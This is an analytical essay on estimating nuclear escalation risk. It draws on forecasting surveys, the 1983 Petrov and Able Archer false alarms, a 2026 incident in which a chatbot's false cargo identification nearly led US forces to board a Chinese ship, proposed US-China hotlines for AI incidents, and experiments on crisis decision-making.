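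Some evidence suggests that the danger has varied over time. Bennett lists twelve well-documented contexts in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. In each, a top leader did something such as advocate their use in a high-level meeting, order a study of it during a crisis, or put nuclear forces on alert. All twelve fall between 1948 and 1973. Either leaders have considered nuclear use less often since then or the later records are still secret. The twelve cases do not narrow the range of estimates much. None ended in nuclear use, but if each had the same chance of doing so, that chance could still have been as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bennett sees a fuller list of close calls as a way to set a lower bound on the risk, because the public record must be missing some.

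Large conventional wars offer another base rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the relative calm after 1940 needs a special explanation. It uses a model in which large wars arrive at a constant rate, which gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Most histories simulated with this model contain a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one, which weakens the argument that the long peace proves nuclear deterrence works. Deterrence may still have reduced the risk, because large wars are so rare that a real decline would be hard to detect.

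### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Engineers had a similar problem with nuclear reactors, which rarely melt down. In the 1970s they formalised a method called probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace the ways a disaster could happen and estimate the probability of each step. According to the National Academies, researchers had applied this kind of analysis to the command and control of American nuclear forces by 1985. The second part of the National Academies' study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), describes the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

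Suppose two analysts estimate the annual risk of one such scenario, and the second thinks the danger at each step is twice as great as the first does.

| Step, given the ones before | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Two nuclear-armed states enter a serious crisis this year | 20% | 40% |
| They fight each other directly | 15% | 30% |
| One puts its nuclear forces on alert | 25% | 50% |
| One uses a nuclear weapon | 5% | 10% |
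| The two sides go on to attack each other's cities | 30% | 60% |
| **All five steps** | **0.011%** | **0.36%** |

No single disagreement looks large, but the final estimates differ by a factor of 32. Analyst A expects such a war about once in 9,000 years and Analyst B about once in 280. The historical record can hardly settle which is right, because the chance of 77 years without such a war is 99 percent under A's estimate and 76 percent under B's, a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.

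The gap is wide because B is more pessimistic at every step. If each analyst were equally likely to be the more pessimistic one at each step, most of the differences would cancel out, and their final estimates would usually differ by only a factor of two. But real experts probably don't disagree at random, because someone who thinks leaders panic easily has a reason to choose a higher figure in every row.

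The condition attached to each probability matters as much as the figure. Suppose governments put nuclear forces on alert in 5 percent of all crises but in half of those that involve direct fighting. An analyst who used 5 percent instead of 50 percent in the third row would understate the total by a factor of ten. A single chain also leaves out other routes to war. The National Academies identify seven classes of scenario, including preemptive attacks, unauthorised launches and wars that a third party provokes. Analysts who omit any scenario they can envision will underestimate the total risk.

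### Carnegie's test of escalation forecasts

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports estimates of such chains by 36 people, including nuclear and country specialists and forecasters with strong records. In three workshops in 2024, they considered hypothetical crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. In one, North Korea fired missiles at a South Korean air base where the allies were preparing to store American nuclear weapons.

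Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from its starting point to 100 more deaths, then to an enemy nuclear alert, enemy nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add routes that skipped steps. For one of the China scenarios, one participant's answers implied about a 1 in 11 chance of a nuclear attack on an American state, while another's implied a chance twenty orders of magnitude smaller.

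The most extreme comparison exaggerates the practical disagreement because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, people who put the risk at 1 in 10 billion and at 1 in a million billion both mean that it can be ignored. But the difference between 1 in 100,000 (five steps with a 10 percent chance each) and 1 in 10 billion (five steps with a 1 percent chance each) does matter. Forecasters can often tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance when they predict ordinary political events.

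Participants were also more confident about the route to war than their discussions suggested. Their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out nuclear war would follow the route each thought most likely, out of sixteen. But participants chose at least five different routes as the most likely in every scenario, so they cannot all have been right.

The Carnegie Endowment attributes the spread mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works, and defends forecasting as a way to expose that disagreement. The method probably also contributed. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and participants did not have to give estimates for routes that skipped steps. An omitted route can add more to the total probability than all the others combined. If the five-step route has a probability of 1 in 100,000, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of jumping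 straight to an attack on an American state makes the total eleven times as high.

### What experts and trained forecasters predict

Stating probabilities as numbers prevents some misunderstandings. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30 percent, but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) uses this example to explain why it asked for explicit probabilities in the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

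The median estimate from 110 experts was 5 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 percent. The survey also included 41 superforecasters, people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments or shown equivalent skill. Their median was 1 percent, and the middle half ran from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Earlier studies covered different events. One was a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected 169 people's predictions about catastrophic risks. The last column below converts each median into a constant annual risk, only so that estimates over different periods can be compared.

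| Asked in | Event | Group | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.24% |
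| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | The same | 401 members of the public | 10% | 0.5% |

Much of the variation arises because the estimates cover different events. A single bomb dropped on a remote military base would count as combat use but would not kill 10 million people. Experts and superforecasters still disagree when they answer the same question, and the gap was wider for some specific dangers. The median expert gave a 1.3 percent chance that, by 2030, a state would launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack, while the median superforecaster gave 0.1 percent.

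Researchers can check forecasts for consistency before anyone knows what will happen. A person's overall estimate must lie between their estimate if some event occurs and their estimate if it does not. About a third of the participants broke this rule at least once, but Williams and colleagues had to discard fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts for such errors.

The group medians are not very consistent with each other either. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. If the overall risk is 5 percent, these figures imply a risk of 11.5 percent with an invasion and about 2.8 percent without one, so the prospect of an invasion would account for more than two-fifths of the total. Yet the median expert saw only a 10 to 15 percent chance that conflict between China and the United States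 would be the main cause of a catastrophe. Medians from different subgroups need not be consistent, and an invasion could be a sign of wider trouble. Still, it would be risky to combine figures like these into a chain of probabilities.

### Why a good record may not carry over

The superforecasters' records are a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. Forecasts of rare events are also much harder to check. If an event with a true probability of 1 percent had 300 independent chances to happen, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that it never did. With one question a year about nuclear war, a forecaster who always said 0.1 percent could therefore look right for centuries even if the true probability were 1 percent.

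The usual way of scoring forecasts makes the problem worse. Many tournaments penalize forecasters by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance to events that happen half the time receives an average penalty 0.04 points higher than one who gives the correct 50 percent. A forecaster who gives a 0.1 percent chance to events that happen 1 percent of the time is wrong by a factor of ten, but the average penalty is less than 0.0001 points higher than for the correct forecast. People can therefore rise to the top of a tournament without showing that they can distinguish small risks from tiny ones.

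Williams and colleagues tried to get an earlier indication of accuracy by asking participants to predict the median expert's answer. The worst-performing third of experts gave a median forecast of 25 percent for a nuclear catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for the best-performing third. The most worried experts may have poor judgment. However, people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with unusual views would probably do badly on this test, even if those views were correct.

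The Carnegie Endowment found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates. Experts in the larger survey came disproportionately from the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe, with very few from Eastern Europe or East Asia. Much of the forecasting about what Russian, Chinese or North Korean leaders would do therefore came from outside observers.

### RAND's questions about a policy option

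A commander or official usually needs to know whether a particular step would make escalation more likely, not how likely nuclear war is by 2045. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, developed a framework for this purpose at RAND, for two US Army commands. They drew on theory, six historical cases, new technologies, and Chinese and Russian writing about escalation. The result is a list of 15 questions about a proposed American action, in five categories:

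- *Geopolitical context* (five questions): how intense the rivalry is, whether the rival is already in a crisis or conflict, whether political stakes such as credibility are high, whether third parties are making matters worse, and whether the action goes well beyond a response in kind.
- *The rival's perception of the threat* (four): whether the action increases the overall American threat, implies a willingness to strike preemptively, endangers sensitive targets such as the leadership, or seems to prepare for a disarming strike.
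- *The rival's perceived interests* (two): whether the action touches on important interests or would cause casualties that create pressure to escalate.
- *The potential for a resolution short of escalation* (three): whether the rival would come to think it could not reach its goals without escalating, whether the United States would seem less willing to compromise, and whether the action could cause inadvertent escalation.
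- *Interactive effects* (one): whether the action would destabilise the nuclear balance.

The framework gives extra weight to several of the factors, but Mazarr and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" and say that escalation risk cannot be reduced to a single number. They do not offer the framework as a way to predict outcomes. Because it is designed to highlight provocation, it can also make a useful deterrent look dangerous. For example, sending more American forces to Europe would meet several of the criteria but might reduce the danger by ruling out Russian aggression.

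At least seven of the 15 questions explicitly concern the rival's perceptions, counting the six in the two categories named for them and the one about reaching its goals. Others do so indirectly, since whether the United States seems less willing to compromise depends on the observer. In a parallel RAND study for the Air Force, all six factors were Chinese perceptions, such as how China saw American hostile intent or threats to its regime.

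The 1950 advance towards the Yalu shows how much depends on these judgments. An assessor who understood Beijing's fears would have marked the advance as a growing threat near China's border, with expanding war aims, in the middle of a war. Acheson, who saw no reason for those fears, could have used the same checklist and found much less to worry about. A checklist can prompt officials to ask what a rival fears, but they still have to judge the answer themselves. If an assessor misreads the rival, the same mistake will distort both the estimate of "actual" risk and the assessment of the leader's error.

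### What "actual risk" can mean

In research on crises, actual risk can only mean a disciplined outside estimate, which may itself be wrong. Researchers make such an estimate by stating the event, the period and the conditions, showing their steps, using evidence that the leaders lacked, and giving a range that reflects real disagreement. The estimate can change long after the crisis, as new evidence appears. One made in 1963 would have missed the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, and one made today may miss evidence that is still in closed archives.

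A range of risk estimates can be enough to show that a leader's misperception mattered. For example, a leader might believe the risk is 0.5 percent when they should back down if it exceeds 1 percent. If careful outside estimates run from 2 to 20 percent, the leader probably made a consequential mistake. If they run from 0.1 to 5 percent, nobody can say whether a better-informed leader would have acted differently. Estimates of nuclear risk often span a range at least as wide as 0.1 to 5 percent, so many claims that a leader exaggerated or ignored the danger are weaker than they sound.

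Researchers can compare the risks of two courses of action in the same crisis more reliably than they can estimate either risk alone, because some of the uncertainty affects both. They have good reason to think that invading Cuba carried a greater immediate risk of nuclear war than the quarantine, which kept American troops away from the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons, even if they cannot tell whether the risk from invading was 5 or 50 percent. Comparing the quarantine with doing nothing is harder, because leaving the missiles in place might have made a later war more likely.

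## False alarms and mistaken intelligence

Outsiders can usually only estimate how dangerous a crisis was. They know more about a false alarm, because it later becomes clear that no missile was in flight or that a suspicious cargo was harmless. Researchers can then trace where the wrong belief came from, who doubted it and how far it spread before somebody stopped it.

Two of the best-known cases date from the autumn of 1983, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was also about to deploy new American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

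### Five missiles that did not exist

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American silos. The computer displayed a warning of one launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. The United States had launched nothing, and the satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

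Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Operators checking the satellites' visual images could see no missiles, and the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles several minutes later, never confirmed an attack. Still, Petrov recalled thinking the odds of a real attack were about even.

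A simple calculation suggests that he had better grounds for doubt than that. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would detect every attack, and that they gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The chance that an alarm was real would then be only about 1 percent. Suppose also that half of all false alarms, but only 1 percent of real attacks, would look like a handful of missiles. The chance that an alarm showing a handful of missiles was real would then be about 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, but they show that almost all of a warning system's alarms can be false even if the system is right on almost every night.

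It is hard to say how close the Soviet Union came to launching its own missiles, partly because most of the details come from recollections that became public only in the 1990s. Petrov had no authority to fire anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the warning would have gone up through the General Staff to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would even have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, but the Russian government had an interest in making its procedures look safe. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater, because people throughout the Soviet system expected an attack and were ready to retaliate quickly. Still, the ground radars would have contradicted the satellites within minutes, so a mistaken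 report from Petrov would probably not have been enough to start a war.

### What Moscow feared during Able Archer

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in a war that began with a conventional attack by the other side. They moved no nuclear weapons and few troops. But the exercise included new message formats, periods of radio silence and a simulated rise to the highest alert level, all of which could also have accompanied preparations for a real attack.

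Soviet intelligence was already looking for such preparations through RYaN, a programme named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB had begun it in 1981, when Andropov was its head. KGB officers abroad had to watch for lights on late at night in government buildings and for rises in the price paid to blood donors, even in Britain, where donors were unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said that his colleagues reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, though they were not alarmed themselves. Moscow could then read the reports as independent support for its fears.

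According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram on the night of 8 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. The telegram gave preparations for a nuclear first strike as one possible explanation. Soviet commanders also put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

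American officials disagreed for years about whether Soviet leaders had really feared war. In a May 1984 estimate, intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of American intelligence agencies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. The board praised the decision not to respond to the Soviet alert but found that the officers who made it had acted on instinct, without guidance on how frightened the Soviets might be.

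Historians are divided too. Nate Jones, who worked for years to get the 1990 review declassified, argues in *Able Archer 83* (2016) that the danger was real. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet officials knew they were watching an exercise and that RYaN was still at an early stage. Others point out that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, does not seem to have discussed Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no sign of a planned attack. In 1990 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been a senior Soviet General Staff officer in 1983, said he did not remember Able Archer, although he had thought NATO's larger autumn exercises dangerous.

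The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because commanders may sensibly prepare for an attack they think unlikely. There is therefore only weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, despite good evidence that some Soviet forces took precautions.

Matching the alert as a precaution could still have been dangerous, because it would have made the KGB's false report true and given the Soviets a better reason to fear an attack. Perroots did not recommend it, which kept the two sides out of the kind of spiral that Jervis describes.

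A week after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. Two months later he gave a conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow. It is unclear how much Able Archer influenced either. But Reagan had begun to consider how the Soviets saw American actions, which Acheson had failed to do with the Chinese in 1950.

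### A Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed the incident, relying on anonymous sources. Some later accounts are misleading about the date. For example, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the incident "last spring", which could mean 2025.

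The error started with intelligence about the ship's manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret government intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

Officials treated a chatbot's identification of a ship's cargo as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look, learned that the identification had come from a chatbot, and called off the operation. Reports differ on how close American troops came to boarding the ship. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept it, but only two said that an armed team was getting ready to board. Ynetnews attributes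 both claims to all four.

The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the claim look as if a trained analyst had checked it. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 ships carry nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 9 of them but also flags 100 harmless ships. Only 9 of the 109 flagged ships, or about 8 percent, would be carrying nuclear components. If the flags reached commanders as formal reports, and the commanders assumed analysts had removed 99 percent of the false ones, they would expect 9 of every 10 reported ships to be carrying nuclear components. If nobody had checked the flags, the true figure would still be about 8 percent. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise both figures, but the format would still have made the evidence seem stronger than it was.

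Petrov could discount his warning because he knew it came from a new satellite system. The officials who received the cargo report did not know at first that it came from a chatbot, so they lacked that reason for doubt. RYaN had a related flaw, since KGB officers in London left their own doubts out of their reports to Moscow. In the cargo and RYaN cases, the people with the most authority to act were less aware than others of how weak the evidence was.

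Military procedures made such an error easier to miss. American officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, and have no single set of rules for checking the output. Several veteran intelligence officials also said that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to work quickly, and that younger analysts may be too willing to trust it. Analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots, including in their estimates of Chinese intentions in 1950, but with AI this mistake may have been quicker to make and harder to recognise.

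### How much one incident can show

The ship incident is good evidence of how a chatbot's error can affect a military operation, provided that CNN's sources described it accurately, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. One source said that it was not an isolated case, but calculating a rate would require counting all the intelligence reports that analysts prepare with AI and how many of them are wrong. To judge whether AI has made errors more common, researchers would also need the error rate for reports written without it. Journalists are more likely to hear about an error that launched aircraft than about one that a supervisor corrected, and they may never hear about errors that nobody noticed.

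Government investigators could find out more. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the incident and reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. Their letter refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination in the ship case. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

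The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. War on the Rocks (2026), an online national security publication, repeats the phrase without mentioning this. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead and China to respond with force rather than a protest. Nobody can know what would have happened if American troops had boarded the ship, and the crew might have let them search it and find nothing.

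In a similar case in 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but the false accusation led only to a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than this agreed inspection in port.

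### Hotlines and advance notice

Governments have tried to make misreadings less dangerous through *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make their military activities more transparent. Unlike arms control, these measures do not limit what weapons a state can have, and there is often no way to verify or enforce them.

The best-known measure for avoiding misjudgment in a crisis is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and its near misses. According to War on the Rocks, American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misjudging their actions. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. Other measures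 set expectations in advance. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to keep encounters between the two navies from turning into crises. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 provided for European and North American governments to announce large military manoeuvres.

Advance notice helps only if it covers the event and reaches the people who might misread it. The Helsinki rules applied to manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, so they did not cover a headquarters exercise like Able Archer, which put few troops in the field. Before the Black Brant scare of 1995, Norway told Russia about its research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a successor to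 the Helsinki rules.

A hotline has a further weakness when one side fears a surprise attack. If Soviet leaders had called Washington on the night of Petrov's alarm, American officials would have denied launching any missiles, whether or not they had. This is another form of Fearon's problem of the bluffer. In the *Yinhe* case, China's denials did not persuade Washington, and only an inspection settled the matter.

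Hotlines are more useful when the caller can offer something a deceiver would be unwilling to give. For example, a government that loses control of a drone could reveal the drone's position and how to disable it. War on the Rocks also argues that rivals who have agreed on what normal behaviour looks like may notice sooner when something is wrong.

### A channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese experts have proposed similar measures for AI. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has held a dialogue on AI and national security with a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026.

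Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that both governments forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

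Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried about a chain of automatic responses, in which one country's defensive AI could react to suspicious activity on a network and the other country could mistake that reaction for an attack and retaliate before anybody understood what had happened. With a hotline, the first government could explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals.

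The United States and China had held no official talks on AI since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), but in May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping decided to start a new dialogue. After the two men met in Washington in September, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in nearly identical wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

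As of early December 2026, the channel appears to be agreed but not yet working. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

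Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication about AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But no written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written agreement would not have prevented the operation against the Chinese ship, because humans were involved at every step, from the analyst who chose to trust the chatbot to the officials who chose to trust the analyst's report.

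The new channel might not have helped in that case either. American officials did not know they had an AI incident to report until they checked the intelligence. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but a denial would have been weak evidence, and the question would have warned the crew. A channel is better suited to cases where one government knows its own system has malfunctioned and wants to tell the other before it retaliates.

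A hotline helps only if somebody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline between the United States and China, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. She attributes this to the Chinese system, in which officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response. That can take days or longer, while an exchange between automated cyber systems could be over in minutes.

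One answer is for the U.S. and Chinese governments to build a relationship before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' regular talks about military safety at sea. They think such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Regular contact would also let each government check the other's past messages against events, which would give it some basis for believing the next one.

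Practice alone would not solve Freeman's problem, because an official who knows their American counterpart well may still lack permission to pick up the phone. The two governments could approve a few messages in advance. A duty officer could then say that an operation was unauthorised or under investigation without waiting days for the leadership to decide on a full response.

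## Experiments and war games with human participants

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) examines whether the presence of a crew explains the stronger response. The two incidents alone cannot show this, because other things also changed in that month, and Russia may have reacted more strongly because it had now lost two aircraft.

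Researchers can write a fictional crisis, change one detail, and randomly assign participants to the versions. For example, an aircraft might have a crew in one version and be empty in the other. With enough participants, the groups will be similar on average in how hawkish and well informed they are, and even in traits nobody thought to measure. If their choices differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail must be responsible. Researchers can therefore vary information or wording while holding the stakes fixed, which the historical record never allows. In real crises, the leaders who feared war most were often those in the most danger, so the effects of fear and danger are hard to separate.

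### Raising the stakes

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, which played American military planners. They had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that they had lost a drone, and the other three learned that they had lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the teams that lost a drone did.

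Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whether or not the aircraft had a crew, the chance that exactly those three would get the version with a crew was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey. They favoured a stronger response when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot survived.

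The teams' discussions suggest this was because the deaths changed how much risk the players would accept more than how much risk they saw. All four teams that had lost a drone and two of the three that had lost a crew worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation. Players who had lost a drone made jokes about it, while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." One officer wanted to respond in kind "even if this risks escalating conflict". In the simple model of a leader's choice, losing a crew raised the level of risk at which the leader would hold back.

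But drones may not make crises safer overall. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation.

Higher stakes also increase support for using nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults, conducted in September and October 2024, before the American war with Iran. Participants read a mock news article in which Iran had attacked the United States, leading to a difficult ground war that the United States was expected to win. They chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner and save American troops. The researchers randomly varied how many troops would die without the bombing, from 100 to 40,000, and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians. One version gave no figure for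 troop deaths.

When the article did not say how many troops were at risk, 13.8 percent of participants offered the smaller strike and 14.8 percent of those offered the larger one preferred it to continuing the war. With 100 troops at risk, support was above 20 percent. With 40,000 at risk, it reached 50 percent for the smaller strike and 35.9 percent for the larger one. The number of civilians who would die made little difference until expected troop deaths reached 8,000. Participants who chose the larger strike to save 100 troops accepted 20,000 civilian deaths for each soldier saved.

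Participants' other attitudes also predicted their answers. Those who held the most punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to favour a nuclear strike as those who held the fewest. Republicans favoured the smaller strike much more often than Democrats (43.5 versus 20.6 percent), but among the most punitive members of each party, about 47 percent favoured it. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so these comparisons do not show that punitiveness causes support for nuclear use.

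The surveys measured support for nuclear use, not how likely participants thought escalation was. A participant who supported a nuclear strike may have thought a wider war was unlikely or may have been willing to risk one. The increase in support when more troops were at risk is therefore evidence about incentives, not about the perceived risk of escalation.

### Same choice, different presentation

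Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues gave everyone a choice between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Participants who had first seen only the larger strike became much more willing to use nuclear weapons.

| Strike seen first | Support for it at first | Later support for the smaller strike | Later support for the larger strike | Later support for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
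| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Part of the rise from 27.6 to 40 percent can be explained without a framing effect. A person can consistently reject killing 2 million civilians but accept killing 100,000, and 31.6 percent of participants chose the smaller strike when it was the only one on offer. The gap between 32.2 and 40 percent is better evidence of a framing effect, because by then both groups had the same options and the same stakes, and differed only in which strike they had seen first. With more than 1,200 people in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Considering 2 million deaths first made some participants more willing to accept 100,000.

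Presidents usually choose from options that advisers have prepared, so the order and range of those options could matter in a real crisis. Slovic and colleagues recommend that any list of nuclear options include genuine non-nuclear ones. Although seeing both strikes together pushed some people towards nuclear use, 59 people who had at first chosen a nuclear strike went back to the ground war.

Time pressure can also change people's choices when the stakes stay the same. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they go with their gut, but lean towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes a time-pressure experiment and an analysis of American officials' language during the Cold War. If they are right, short deadlines make crises more dangerous even when leaders have all the facts they need.

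Framing can also make it easier to back down. An experiment during a trade war between the United States and China, described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found that presenting an outcome as a win in certain ways reduced the public backlash the Chinese government faced for de-escalating. The United States could undermine this effort by claiming a win in the same way, even if it was the side backing down. A leader who claims victory to calm voters at home may therefore make it harder for the rival to de-escalate.

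### Imagining the rival's view

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used survey experiments on the public in China and the United States to test how considering the other side's point of view affects support for escalation. Doing so should reduce tension if rivals arm because each fails to see how frightening it looks to the other. The experiments found evidence of the kind of thinking that produces a security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people supported, but it could often increase support for escalation instead of cooperation.

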